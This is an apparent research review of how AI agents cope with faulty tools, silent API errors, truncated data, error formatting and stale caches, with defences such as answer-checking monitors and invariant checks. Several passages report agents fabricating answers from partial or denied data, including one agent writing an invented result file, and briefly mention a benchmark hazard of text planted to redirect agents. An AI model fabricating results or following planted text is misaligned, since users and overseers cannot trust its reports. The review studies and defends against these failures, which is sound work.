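Kraishan counted a run as recovered if it left the environment in the same state as a clean run by the same model. Two clean runs matched 63.3% of the time. Only a missing tool clearly reduced this rate, to 39.9%, while after a silent fault it was 60.4%. This measure can miss errors, because an agent that reads a wrong value may leave every file and booking in order and still report the wrong value to the user.

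Asking agents to be more careful has had mixed results. Kraishan told agents to check briefly after every call whether the result was as expected, and detection of silent faults went from 60.6% to 59.6%. Zhang and colleagues made three models treat every result as potentially unreliable and consider, in a separate step, whether to verify it. All three then noticed more errors and called the source tool again more often, but task completion rose only slightly, and not at all for Claude Opus 4.8. The simple warning that worked so well for the broken calculator seems to help much less in the middle of a longer task.

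### Checking answers with a monitor

Kaynar and colleagues also tested a monitor, a second and stronger model that watches the agent. Once an error message has appeared, it reviews each further step and can send advice, for example to stop repeating a call that will never work. When the agent submits its final answer, the monitor applies up to four checks:

1. If the task asks for a sum, average or count, a program recalculates it from the rows the agent retrieved.
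2. A program looks for the answer's main values in the tool outputs and rejects the answer if none of them appears there.
3. If the answer contains no value to check, the agent has to restate it.
4. The monitoring model judges whether the answer addresses the question.

The agent may revise a rejected answer once. Most of the checks run as ordinary code because an earlier version, which only asked the model whether an answer was fabricated, performed poorly. Of the earlier version's 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones.

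With the monitor, correct recovery rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. The two Llama agents improved most. Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated less often but also gave fewer correct answers. The recalculation misread some tasks and rejected correct answers, so a better monitor might have improved the overall results further.

The monitor helped least with truncated data, where fabrication fell from 38.3% to 32.1%. It never stepped in during 224 of the 324 runs with that fault, because no error message had appeared. The checks on the final answer could not help much either, because a total calculated from half the rows matches the rows the agent received. Giving each of five parallel agents its own monitor would not solve this, because all five monitors would compare the answers with the same incomplete data.

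### How the harness passes on an error

The harness determines where an error message appears in the model's input. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, tested how much the placement matters with 13 open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. They used temporary errors, errors that a corrected call would fix, and errors that the agent could not fix and should report to the user.

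In their first experiment, Woo and colleagues tested six models. When the error stayed in the tool's reply, where harnesses normally leave it, five of the six retried the call after a temporary error in at most 37% of cases. When the researchers moved the error into a note in the user's message and removed the failed call from the record, the same five almost always did the right thing.

As a side effect, the same change made the Llama models keep calling tools after errors that no retry could fix. Llama-3.3-70B stopped correctly in 95% of cases with the normal record but in only 2% after the change. When Woo and colleagues kept the failed call in the record and added the same note after it as a new user message, the model stopped in every case. Moving the note worked better than strengthening its wording. Llama-3.1-8B ignored an explicit order not to call any tool again in all 60 cases,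 but stopped in 59 of 60 when a new user message followed the failed call.

Woo and colleagues built the better format into the software that runs the model and tested it on Zhu and colleagues' ToolMaze benchmark. Success on loud faults rose by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for larger ones. The software had to infer the type of each error from its text and gave the right advice for only 30% of the loud errors. A version that was given the type of every error raised success by a further 17 to 19 points. The new format made no measurable difference on Kraishan's tasks.

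In a small test, Woo and colleagues denied a coding agent access to data it needed. The agent reported the problem in all 12 runs with the new format, but in only 7 of 12 without it. In the other 5, it wrote a result file whose contents it must have made up.

Parallel attempts normally run in the same harness, so a poor format for error messages affects all of them. For example, if the harness deletes failed calls from the agents' context, five Llama agents using the same expired access key may all keep calling the API until they run out of steps, even though the API returns a clear error each time. Fixing the harness once would help all five.

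### Four attempts in a degraded world

BACKDROP, the benchmark in Lia and Roy Dipta's *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), adds four hazards to tasks in a simulated set of nine apps. Only one is a tool fault. When the agent tries to change something, such as by making a payment, the app returns a general server error that doesn't show whether the change went through. Lia and Roy Dipta ran 13 of their 16 models four times on each task, with the same hazards present every time.

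The tools work properly under the other three hazards. Someone other than the user may ask the agent to depart from the user's instructions, a record may contain text meant to redirect the agent, or a message may include a request to change something in an app unrelated to the task.

With all four hazards present, 12 of the 13 models solved fewer tasks in four attempts than in one attempt without the hazards. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 92.5% of the tasks in one attempt without hazards. With them, it solved 29.5% per attempt and only 44.0% at least once in four attempts. If each attempt had independently had a 29.5% chance of solving each task, four attempts would have solved about 75%, so retrying appears to help little when every attempt meets the same conditions.

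The comparison does not show how well four attempts cope with a broken tool alone, however. Requests from other people caused the largest loss, 42.2% of the tasks that a model passed in the clean world, while the tool fault by itself cost 21.8%. That average also hides large differences between models:

| Model | Clean world | With the tool fault only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 96.6% | 96.2% |
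| GPT-6 Astra | 90.8% | 91.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 79.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.1% | 64.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 58.6% | 38.3% |

This loud fault thus caused almost no drop in performance for two of the strongest models. Kaynar and colleagues, Kraishan, and Zhang and colleagues did not test these two models with silent faults, so it is still unclear whether the models would also catch a plausible wrong value.

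An agent can respond differently to the same fault in different attempts. In two runs of one task, Claude Sonnet 5 had to send 200 dollars to each of eight coworkers. Its first payment, to a coworker named Alex, went through, but the app returned an error. In one run, the agent looked up its payments, found the one to Alex and paid the other seven coworkers. In the other, it started over and paid Alex a second time.

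The benchmark's check passed both attempts, because it verified the recipients and that each payment was 200 dollars. A developer who relied on that check could have selected the attempt with the double payment. If the attempts had used a real account instead of separate simulated ones, choosing the better attempt afterwards would not have recovered the money.

### What this implies for parallel attempts

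None of these six studies reports a vote among several attempts that encountered the same fault. Any conclusion about groups is therefore an inference from single agents, and it depends on the type of fault.

Truncated data is the most worrying case. In the RetryRealistic runs with that fault, 49% of the answers agents gave were fabricated. If five agents add up the same half of a table, they get the same wrong total, so the wrong answers would not split the vote. A vote would then be little better than a coin toss. Where the truncation actually removed rows, the wrong total would probably win, and adding more agents would not help, for the same reason that the voting floor described earlier exists.

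After a refusal, such as a permission error, most agents admit failure. At Kaynar and colleagues' rates, 78% of attempts would report that the data was unavailable, 15% would fabricate an answer and 7% would be correct. If the developer discarded the attempts without an answer, 70% of the remaining answers would be fabricated. If the five attempts in a group were independent, at least one would fabricate an answer in 56% of groups, and at least one would be correct in only 29%. The admissions should count in the vote because they are the best evidence that something is wrong with the tools.

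Several attempts might also help reveal a silent fault, since one agent may notice what another missed. With Kraishan's rates and independent attempts, at least one of five agents would object to a wrong value in 99% of cases, but also to a correct value in 79% of cases, so a single objection is almost worthless as an alarm. If the developer requires at least three objections, the alarm would be raised for 66% of wrong values and 12% of correct ones, which is far more useful. Real groups would do worse if some wrong values are hard for every agent to spot, as the category errors in *RITE* suggest.

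The main unknown is how much parallel attempts differ when they meet the same fault. In RetryRealistic, the type of fault explained 6.1% of the variance in fabrication and the choice of model explained 3.8%. Small shares like these are common when each run has a yes-or-no outcome. The remaining 90% or so comes partly from chance, which would make parallel attempts differ, and partly from differences between tasks, which would not, because parallel attempts all work on the same task. These figures therefore do not show that five agents would respond independently to a shared fault.

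Using a different model for some attempts may help, as the difference between DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 suggests. But silent errors cut the success rate of every model in *RITE* by about half or more. A mixed group would benefit only if different models failed on different errors, and Zhang and colleagues report the loss for each model separately.

Kaynar and colleagues ran every combination of agent, task and fault three times and released the records. A researcher could use them to answer part of the question by counting how often all three runs gave the same wrong answer.

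## APIs that return wrong answers without an error

In most of the experiments above, researchers planted the wrong values. Real APIs also produce them, often because a server skips the part of a request it cannot process and answers the rest. *SilentProbe* follows programmers in calling this lenient handling. A strict server would return an error instead.

### How a successful reply can be wrong

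None of the replies in the table below contained an error message. The filter examples come from Dip and colleagues and from *SilentProbe*. The shortened page is an illustrative example from *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026), an audit of scientific tools. The last two rows come from *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026), a study of an AI research assistant for a historical archive in New York.

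| What goes wrong | Request | Reply | Resulting error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misnamed filter ignored | Genes that match a search term, with the filter "organism=human" | 37,885, the count without the filter | 24 times the correct count of 1,567 |
| Badly formatted value dropped | Vice presidents at companies with "51-200" employees, where the API expects "51,200" | 160,884, the count for companies of any size | Almost six times the correct count of 28,417 |
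| Unknown value matches nothing | The same search with "vice_president", where the API expects "vp" | 0 | The agent concludes that there are none |
| Page cut short | All matching records, of which there are 10,000 | The first 1,000 | The agent treats a tenth of the data as all of it |
| Total capped | Documents from 1920 | "Found 20 document(s)" | The archive holds 4,772 |
| Wrong identifier accepted | A page scan, requested with a document's number | A scan of an unrelated item | The agent cites the wrong item |

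Dip and colleagues sent each of 15 public research APIs an unfiltered query, a correctly filtered query, and two or three queries with plausible but wrong filter names. Ten of the APIs returned exactly the unfiltered count for at least one wrong name. ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules, had the largest error, returning 2,921,148 results instead of 4,225, about 691 times the correct number. iNaturalist, which collects wildlife sightings, returned 18,185 instead of 11,212. The iNaturalist error may be harder for an agent to notice because 18,185 is a plausible count.

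Three of the APIs also ignored mistyped values, such as a malformed date, in all 15 trials. Of the 14 APIs where the researchers could test page limits, six returned fewer records than requested without an error. One of those six, ClinicalTrials.gov, had rejected the misnamed filters, so counting it brings the number of APIs with at least one silent fault to 11 of 15. The researchers tried only a few mistakes on each API, so the result shows that these faults exist in widely used services but is a poor guide to how common they are elsewhere.

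A fault can also arise between the API and the model. In the archive that Jeffries studied, the database search worked, but the tool fetched at most 20 documents, and the code that turned the result into text counted only those. For each of 90 years, the archive held more than 20 documents. Harnesses may also shorten results. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) describes a harness that cut tool results after a fixed length. In a replay of 864 recorded results, the cut damaged every result above the limit, but only 2.5% of calls returned results that long, so a developer who inspects a handful of calls would probably miss the defect.

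Singh and colleagues traced the causes of 91 confirmed silent failures in 15 biological databases and tools. The API caused 52 of them, and the wrapper, the code that connects the agent to the API, caused 25. For example, the wrapper for ClinVar, a database of genetic variants, left out the field that shows which laboratory submissions count towards a variant's overall classification. Every agent that uses the wrapper lacks that field, even though the API supplies it. Singh and colleagues looked for failures where documentation or bug reports suggested them, so their numbers don't give a failure rate.

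A shortened reply is much less dangerous if it includes the true total. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents on reservation searches with two matching records. When the tool returned only the first match, the newest models acted on it in 93 to 100% of runs. When the reply also contained "total_matches: 2" and "has_more: true", they never did. Of 36 older agents, 23 still acted in more than half of their runs when they saw the count, and 6 did so when the tool listed both records.

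Jeffries found a similar effect with three recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. When the tool's text omitted the total number of results, 62% of answers made a false or unsupported claim, such as that the archive held exactly 20 documents. No answers did when the text began by stating the total, for example "Showing the first 20 of 4772 documents". The revised text also told the model how to treat the results, so the total may not explain the whole improvement. Models that checked a false answer against the tool's text accepted it all 30 times with the incomplete wording and rejected it all 30 times with the revised wording. As with the fabrication from partial data that Kaynar and colleagues measured, the text that led to these errors gave the model no reason to doubt it.

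### Why wrong documentation misleads every agent

An agent usually cannot see a tool's code, so even a careful agent will copy a wrong filter name from the documentation. Dip and colleagues tested this with counting questions about nine real APIs. With the right documentation, seven open models (models that anyone can download) answered 92.1% of the questions correctly. When the researchers replaced one filter name in each API's documentation with a name that the API silently ignores, the share of correct answers fell to 3.5%, and 89.8% of runs ended in a wrong count. Three versions of GPT-5.6 did better, but still gave wrong counts in 57.8% of runs.

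Mismatches between a tool's documentation and its code are common. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, examined 19,200 tools on 2,214 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. Their automated checker, based on a language model, found mismatches in 9.93% of the tools and in at least one tool on 35% of the servers. Its verdicts matched human labels for 96.75% of 400 real tools. One tool was described as providing local weather forecasts but looked up exchange rates. Another was described as asking for the user's approval before submitting a financial order, but submitted it immediately. About a quarter of the mismatches were undisclosed side effects, such as changed file permissions, which don't necessarily make an answer wrong.

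Documentation can also mislead by leaving things out. *SilentProbe* covers a commercial people-search API whose description of the "department" filter gave "executive" as an example but did not mention the 17 other values the researchers later found. An agent looking for information security staff would have had to guess that the API files them under "it". Models tried "security", "cybersecurity" and "infosec", and the API returned zero results each time. Across four such tasks, twelve models from eight families missed the accepted value in all 88 attempts.

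This matters for parallel attempts because the models' guesses were so similar. Across all tasks, the models made 815 tool calls, but these produced only 44 distinct API requests. Random word choice makes two attempts differ in their wording, but the differences often disappear when the model fills in a request with three fields. Using a mix of models would not have helped with the department filter either, since none of the twelve models found a valid value.

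In 94 runs that ended with zero results, agents tried another value 11 times and never recovered. One agent dropped the filter and received 42,619,384 rows. In 41% of the 94 runs, the agent told the user that no such people existed, sometimes with a caveat, and in 12% it invented a figure.

Putting the accepted values into the schema, the machine-readable description of the tool, reduced failures from 88 of 88 to 0 of 89. A schema shows the model its options and lets a program reject any other value before the request is sent. In a wider test with 27 vendors, *SilentProbe* reports no silent failures among 111 requests that broke a rule in the schema, but 44 among 61 requests that broke a rule stated only in prose.

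In 110 of the 111 cases, the error came from Monid, the intermediary the researchers used to contact the vendors, and the request never reached the vendor's server. The test therefore shows that a program can enforce whatever a schema contains, but it reveals little about how the vendors' own servers would have handled those requests. The researchers disclose that they are affiliated with Monid.

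Agents can also make a shared mistake when every value they send is valid. The documentation for a car-sales API listed the conditions "used or new", although the API also accepted "cpo" for certified pre-owned cars. When asked to find certified pre-owned cars, models searched for used cars in all 23 attempts and received 21 plausible rows. The API returned what they requested, so only a comparison with the user's original request could reveal the error.

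### Faults that repeat on every call

Dip and colleagues built AgentOrchBench, the benchmark behind the catalogue example, to measure how often agents report a silently wrong count. Its 36 questions each combine two or three conditions on the 400 records. In the main experiment, the API had one of six faults:

- it dropped the last condition
- it ignored any condition on a certain field
- it joined the conditions with "or" instead of "and"
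- it capped the count at five
- it added one to the count
- it disregarded the word "not"

The fault stayed on for the whole run and affected every call.

Without any protection, the seven open models reported a wrong count in 74.0% of the runs with a fault and a correct one in 16.4%. These figures overstate how well the models coped, because the questions rarely call for "not" and so the last fault usually left the count intact. Only 6.2% of runs with that fault ended in a wrong answer, compared with between 77 and 93% for the other five faults.

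GPT-5.6 Sol gave wrong counts in 89.4% of runs, a higher rate than the open models or its sister models Terra (62.3%) and Luna (59.0%). The questions were not too hard for Sol, since it was the most accurate of the three when the API worked, at 98.6%. When the API is faulty, a model that sends the intended query more reliably also receives the wrong count more often.

Some of these faults could make parallel agents disagree. Suppose the catalogue API drops whichever condition comes last. Agents that put the tumour condition last get 230, as before. An agent that puts it first gets the count of all tumour samples, say 150. A vote would still choose a wrong number, but the disagreement would give the developer a reason to look at the API. If the API instead ignores the tumour field wherever it appears, every agent gets 230.

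### Sending each call twice

The simplest defence is blind retry. The harness sends every call twice and gives the agent only the second reply. On AgentOrchBench, this left 74.4% of answers wrong. On the nine real APIs with altered documentation, 89.5% of answers were wrong with blind retry and 89.8% without it. Repeating the same request triggers the same bug, so the second reply contains the same wrong count.

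Repetition does help if the fault clears. Dip and colleagues also used ToolMaze, the benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, where they could control how long a silent fault lasted. The table gives the share of tasks agents completed.

| | Fault on the first call | Fault on the first two calls | Fault on every call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without blind retry | 39.9% | 32.5% | 25.6% |
| With blind retry | 60.4% | 56.0% | 27.0% |

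If only the first call is faulty, the harness discards the wrong reply and keeps the correct one. If the first two calls are faulty, both replies to the agent's first request are wrong. The retry probably helped in that case because the agents in both rows also received warnings about suspicious results, and any further call they made reached a working tool.

Blind retry is risky when a call changes something. On ToolMaze, it repeated a simulated booking, payment or message 2.36 times per run. MDN's *Idempotent*, a reference page for web developers, defines a request as idempotent if sending it several times is intended to have the same effect as sending it once. Deleting a record is idempotent because a second request leaves it deleted. POST requests, which web services commonly use to create bookings and payments, are not guaranteed to be idempotent.

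One safeguard is an idempotency key, a unique label that the client attaches to a request so that the server can recognise a repeat and not carry it out again. Jena and Dalal (2023) proposed a standard way to send these keys in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*. Another safeguard is to check whether the action has already taken effect before retrying it. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) recommends this for actions that succeed although the agent sees an error or a timeout.

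If five parallel agents each create their own idempotency key for the same booking, the server treats their requests as five separate bookings and makes all five. Checking for an existing booking first does not help if all five agents check before any of them has booked. The developer can avoid the problem by letting every agent prepare the booking but only the selected agent submit it.

### Checking one count against another

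A different query can reveal a fault that a repeated one cannot. Dip and colleagues built SilentGuard, an addition to the harness that sends such queries automatically and compares the results with an invariant, a relation that must hold on any correctly working API. For counts, the invariant is

N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

N is the number of matching records. Every record that meets condition A either meets condition B or doesn't, so the counts for those two groups must add up to the count for A.

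In the catalogue, let A be "passed quality control" and B be "comes from a tumour". A working API returns 90 for "A and B", 140 for "A and not B", and 230 for "A", so the first two counts add up to the third. An API that ignores the tumour condition returns 230 for all three queries. The first two counts then add up to 460 instead of 230, which shows that the API has not processed the request correctly.

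The next table applies the check to other faults, using invented numbers. In this example, 150 of the 400 records come from a tumour, and 20 of the non-tumour records that passed quality control are labelled "tumour-adjacent".

| API behaviour | A and B | A and not B | A | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works correctly | 90 | 140 | 230 | Passes |
| Ignores B | 230 | 230 | 230 | Fails |
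| Uses "or" instead of "and" | 290 | 340 | 230 | Fails |
| Caps counts at five | 5 | 5 | 5 | Fails |
| Adds one to every count | 91 | 141 | 231 | Fails |
| Disregards "not" | 90 | 90 | 230 | Fails, although 90 is correct |
| Matches any label that starts with "tumour" | 110 | 120 | 230 | Passes, although 110 is wrong |

If a query has more than two conditions, SilentGuard repeats the test for each one, which takes two extra queries per condition. The test assumes that every record either meets a condition or fails it, so records with missing values can make the equation fail on a working API. A live database whose totals change between queries can do the same. The equation held for all 25 live queries that Dip and colleagues tried.

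If an API returns a list of records, the harness can check whether every record matches the filter. It can also change a filter's value and check whether the count changes. This check caught 26 of the 28 ignored filter names in the probe of public APIs. If an API publishes a list of its parameters, the harness can reject any parameter not on the list before sending the request.

That last check accounted for most of the improvement on the nine real APIs with altered documentation. Used alone, it cut wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.0% and raised correct ones from 3.5% to 70.8%. The agent received an error message and the list of permitted parameters, so it could often correct its request. But the check cannot catch a bad value under a valid parameter name. When the documentation for iNaturalist gave the wrong date format, the parameter check alone left every answer wrong. SilentGuard, which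 also varied the filter's value, left 20.0% wrong, but almost entirely by withholding answers, and only 2.9% were correct.

### Evidence, permission and enforcement

A failed check is evidence that a count is wrong, but the agent may report the count anyway. Dip and colleagues therefore also tested permission to abstain, an instruction that allows the agent to answer that the count cannot be determined, and enforcement, in which the harness blocks counts that fail the check. The table gives averages for the seven open models on AgentOrchBench.

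| Method | Evidence from extra queries | Permission to abstain | Enforcement | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | No | No | No | 74.0% |
| General advice to be cautious | No | Yes | No | 73.3% |
| Second model blocks suspicious counts | No | When it blocks | Yes | 70.8% |
| Warning after a failed check | Yes | No | No | 70.1% |
| Warning and permission | Yes | Yes | No | 18.2% |
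| SilentGuard | Yes | When it blocks | Yes | 1.7% |

Advice or blocking by a second model made little difference without the extra queries, because a wrong count looks like any other number. When the second model could also see the results of those queries, blocking left 6.1% of answers wrong, while advice left 71.2% wrong.

Agents noticed the warnings. Their stated confidence fell from 1.00 in fault-free runs to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. They still gave the number, apparently because they thought giving an answer was better than giving none. Explicitly allowing them to abstain helped most models a great deal, but the share of wrong answers still ranged from 0 to 59% across models.

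SilentGuard leaves fewer decisions to the model. If a count fails the check twice, the harness removes it from the reply. The harness accepts a final answer only if its count comes from a query that passed, and after rejecting two answers, it reports that the count cannot be determined. With this method, each open model gave wrong answers in at most 3.7% of runs, and average accuracy on fault-free tasks stayed at 84.9%. But when the harness left the failed count visible and still accepted only counts that passed, 8.8% of answers were wrong, often because agents rewrote the query until some other count passed.

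The GPT-5.6 models also benefited most from enforcement. A warning with permission to abstain cut Sol's wrong answers to 2.3%, but left Terra at 35.9% and Luna at 45.1%. SilentGuard brought all three to 1.4% or lower. Asking these models to run the check themselves reduced wrong answers to 4.5%, but accuracy on fault-free tasks dropped from 92.1% to 20.4%, probably because the models refused to answer most questions.

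### What the check costs and what it misses

SilentGuard prevents wrong answers mostly by having the models give no answer. In 95.8% of runs with a fault, the open models said that the count could not be determined, and correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4% of these runs. For every 100 such runs, the user loses 14 correct answers and avoids 72 wrong ones. This is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least a fifth as much harm as a correct one does good. More attempts would not recover the missing answers, because every attempt would use the same API and the same check.

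The trade-off between answering fewer questions and giving fewer wrong answers depends on how often faults occur. If a quarter of runs had a fault, SilentGuard would answer 67% of the questions, and 3.3% of its answers would be wrong. Without it, the agents would answer 90%, and 24.6% of their answers would be wrong.

The 1.7% figure also applies only to the faults Dip and colleagues had in mind when designing the check. After finalising the design, they wrote six new faults and tested the harness without a model. SilentGuard cut wrong answers from 61.1% to 24.5%, but correct answers also fell, from 38.9% to 19.0%. All the remaining wrong answers came from faults that leave the equation intact, as in the "tumour-adjacent" example. The researchers also built an API that falsified its counts so that they still added up, and the check caught at most 2.8% of the false counts. Detecting such a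 fault requires an independent data source, as does detecting an API that answers every query from the same outdated copy of a database.

Instead of abstaining, the harness can repair a failed count automatically. It recalculates the count by another route and releases the result if it passes a check of its own. On the original faults, repair gave correct answers in 57.3% of runs and wrong ones in 3.0%. But on the 216 runs with new faults, it released 102 wrong counts and marked 49 of them as verified. Parallel attempts would make this worse, since five harnesses with the same repair code would probably produce the same wrong number and mark it as verified.

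Outsiders can check much of this work, but not all of it. The code, the tasks and the invented records are public, and the researchers offer most of the logs on request. But they ran the GPT-5.6 models on AgentOrchBench using an internal platform at the biotechnology company Genentech, whose policy forbids releasing the logs, so nobody outside the company can recount the 89.4% for Sol. The researchers also added these runs after the planned experiments and did not write down predictions for them beforehand, as they had for the planned ones. The 18.2% average for warnings with permission includes some runs of an open model, Nemotron-3-Ultra, on the same platform. Without that model the average is 19.6%, so the comparison between warnings and enforcement does not depend on it.

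## Cached and outdated data

If a cache between an agent and an API returns an earlier reply, the agent can receive a wrong value even though the API has no bug. This is likely to affect several parallel agents at once, because agents working on the same task tend to make the same calls, as those in the *SilentProbe* tests did. Starting each attempt in a clean sandbox removes files left by earlier attempts, but it does not empty a cache outside the sandbox.

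### How a tool-result cache works

A tool-result cache keeps a tool's replies so that later calls can reuse them. Each entry has a key, a stored result and an expiry time. The key identifies the request and usually combines the tool's name with the values the agent sent. The cache handles each call as follows:

1. It builds a key from the call and looks for an entry with that key.
2. If it finds one that has not expired, it returns the stored result, and the tool never receives the call. This is a hit.
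3. Otherwise, it forwards the call to the tool, passes the reply to the agent and stores it with a new expiry time. This is a miss.

Some calls are unsuitable for caching. If an agent asks a tool to send a message, a cache hit would return "message sent" without sending anything. *ToolCaching* (Zhai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a language model to sort calls by type. By default, its cache keeps real-time data for 60 seconds, results of computations for 300 seconds and static knowledge for an hour, and does not store replies to commands.

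Suppose five agents each need the current price of the same laptop, and a cache keeps every reply for ten minutes. One minute after the first agent's call, the shop raises the price from $900 to $950.

| Time | Event | Price the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Agent 1 calls: a miss, stored until 10:10 | $900, correct |
| 10:01 | The shop raises the price to $950 | |
| 10:02 | Agent 2 calls: a hit | $900, outdated |
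| 10:04 | Agent 3 calls: a hit | $900, outdated |
| 10:06 | Agent 4 calls: a hit | $900, outdated |
| 10:09 | Agent 5 calls: a hit | $900, outdated |
| 10:10 | The entry expires | |

Because of the cache, all five agents vote for the old price, $900, and repeating the call before 10:10 returns the same price. Without the cache, four of the five would have reported the current price, $950, and it would have won the vote.

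### When the cache stores an error or half a page

Now suppose the shop's API is down for thirty seconds at 10:00, and the cache stores the error that Agent 1 receives. The API soon recovers, but the other four agents still get the error from the cache. The brief fault now lasts ten minutes, so starting the attempts a few minutes apart no longer helps.

If the API delivers only half a page, the cache may store that half as if it were complete. Every later agent then receives truncated data. In Kaynar and colleagues' experiment, truncated data led to more fabrication than any other fault. The agents get no error message that would prompt them to retry, and a retry would return the same half page.

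Commercial search services do store errors. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) tested services that fetch web pages for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI models. They put test pages, each with a unique code, on two websites of their own. The code in an answer showed which version of the page the service had used, and the website's log showed whether it had requested the page again.

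In one test, researchers asked each service a question while a page was returning an error, then repaired the page and asked again after a delay. Anthropic's service never requested the repaired page, even after delays of up to about 11 hours, and its answers still described the page as broken. xAI's service soon found the repaired page if the error had been "service unavailable" or "forbidden", but not if it had been "not found". OpenAI's service sent no new request for about 25 minutes. After that it fetched the repaired page, but its answer still quoted the original error in 70% of trials.

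A developer who controls the cache can avoid this by not storing errors, or by storing them for only a few seconds. But then all five agents may keep calling an API that is already overloaded.

### Old entries, faulty keys and false matches

The laptop price was wrong because the entry was too old. A cache hit can also be wrong when the entry is only seconds old, either because the cache key leaves out something that affects the answer or because the cache matches two different questions to the same entry. A shorter expiry time does not fix either fault.

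It is easy to leave time out of a cache key. *Evaluating Temporal Semantic Caching and Workflow Optimization in Agentic Plan-Execute Pipelines* (Merchant, Bhure and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about what happened "yesterday". If the key contains only the words of the question, an answer stored late on Monday can reach an agent that asks early on Tuesday, when "yesterday" means a different day. The cache described in the paper replaces such words with actual dates before it looks for a match.

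A cache key can also omit the user. If two customers' agents both request "my open orders" and the key contains only those words, the second agent receives the first customer's orders. Chen and colleagues tested the search services for a similar leak with web addresses that contained a customer's identifier, and found none. Before fetching the page, Anthropic's service removed three of the five identifiers they tried, so every account received the same generic copy. This protects privacy, but an agent that needed the customer's own version would not get it.

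For parallel coding agents, the cache key may need to identify the machine as well as the command. Suppose five agents edit separate copies of a program and then call a tool with the same command, "run the test suite". If the key contains only the command, the cache returns the first agent's results to the other four, which may then see "all tests passed" even though their own code is broken.

A semantic cache looks for a stored question with a similar meaning instead of an identical key. It turns each question into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compares the lists. This lets it match reworded questions, but questions about different objects can also have almost the same embedding. In Merchant and colleagues' example from industrial maintenance, a question about the efficiency sensor on Chiller 6 closely resembles one about Chiller 9, although the two need different data.

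One test of a cache used 80 questions, of which 48 were rewordings of questions whose answers it already held and 32 were not. The cache returned 36 hits, but 9 of them, a quarter, were false matches for questions it held no answer to, even though a second model checked each candidate match. A typical response was about 32 times faster on a hit.

A semantic cache can also reduce the variety that makes parallel attempts useful. Five agents may word a web search differently and find different sources. If the cache treats their searches as equivalent, all the agents receive the results of whichever search came first.

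### What caching saves and what it costs

Agents repeat many calls. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) analysed one day of searches by a question-answering agent with many users. The agent made 373,678 search calls, and 67.3% of them were for queries that occurred more than once. Each call took 1.3 seconds on average.

A ten-minute cache would have removed 35.2% of the redundant calls and saved 27 hours of waiting, or 19.3% of total search time. If every repeat of a query counts as redundant, the cache would have removed about 19% of all search calls, which is consistent with the time saved. Chang and colleagues did not measure how many of the reused results were out of date.

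Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon (2026) measured stale cache hits in *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*. They collected 8,072 questions and added rewordings to bring the total to 31,201. They fetched web pages for the original questions, then fetched them again after 1, 12 and 24 hours and after 7 days. A hit counted as stale if any page behind it had changed since the cache stored it. The table compares the results after 24 hours for a conventional semantic cache and two versions of their system, FreshCache.

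| Cache | Stale hits, as a share of all hits | Searches avoided, as a share of all queries |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic cache with fixed expiry times | 14.9% | 72% |
| FreshCache with a simple formula | 3.3% | 98% |
| FreshCache with a learned model | 0.1% | 97% |

FreshCache estimates the risk that stored data has changed before reusing it. The simple version starts from this formula:

P(page has changed) = 1 − 2^(−t/h)

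Here t is the age of the entry and h is the half-life, the time after which half of the pages of that type have changed. The fitted half-lives were 3 hours for fast-changing facts such as live scores and prices, 15 hours for news and financial facts, and 22 days for historical facts and definitions. A page with live scores therefore has a 21% chance of having changed after one hour, and a page about history has a 3% chance after one day.

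For complete answers, FreshCache uses a stricter version of the formula and allows a risk of at most 10%, so it can reuse an answer about live scores for about 18 minutes and one about history for just over two days. When an answer is too risky to reuse, FreshCache may still reuse the list of links from the earlier search and fetch the pages again.

The learned model also considers features such as how often a website usually changes. Its 0.1% figure may not hold in other settings. It found far fewer hits on two other sets of questions, and Mansoor and colleagues recommend the simple version for questions unlike those used in training.

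A page can change without making the stored answer wrong, for example when only a banner or view count is new. Mansoor and colleagues had a small language model judge 396 detected changes, and it rated 34.3% as making the stored answer wrong. If that share applied to every cache, about 5% of hits would give a wrong answer with fixed expiry times and about 1% with the simple FreshCache.

These rates are averages over individual cache hits. If five attempts use the same cache entry, they all get the same answer, right or wrong. With fixed expiry times, roughly one such group in twenty would therefore start from a wrong answer.

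### Old answers from search services

Developers who switch off their own cache may still receive old data from a search service. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reused pages across accounts and across models from the same company in every completed trial. Five agents running different Claude models on separate accounts could therefore all read the same outdated copy. Websites can attach instructions about how long others may reuse a page, but OpenAI's and xAI's services ignored all 19 settings the researchers tried. Anthropic's service began to follow the strictest one, "no-store", partway through the study.

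The researchers asked each service about a web page, changed the page at the same address and asked again to see how soon the answers reflected the change. Anthropic's and xAI's services gave outdated answers for a day or more. OpenAI's service used its old copy for about 30 minutes and then requested the page again. The website's log showed that the site had sent the new version, but about 60% of the follow-up answers still quoted the old one.

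Chen and colleagues guess that the service may answer from the copy it already holds and use the new fetch only to update that copy for the next question. Outdated answers used about a third fewer input tokens (the pieces of text a model reads), as if the model had not read a new page. The website also received exactly one request per question, whether or not the answer was outdated. Both observations are consistent with the guess, but the researchers could not confirm it because OpenAI hides the service's internal steps.

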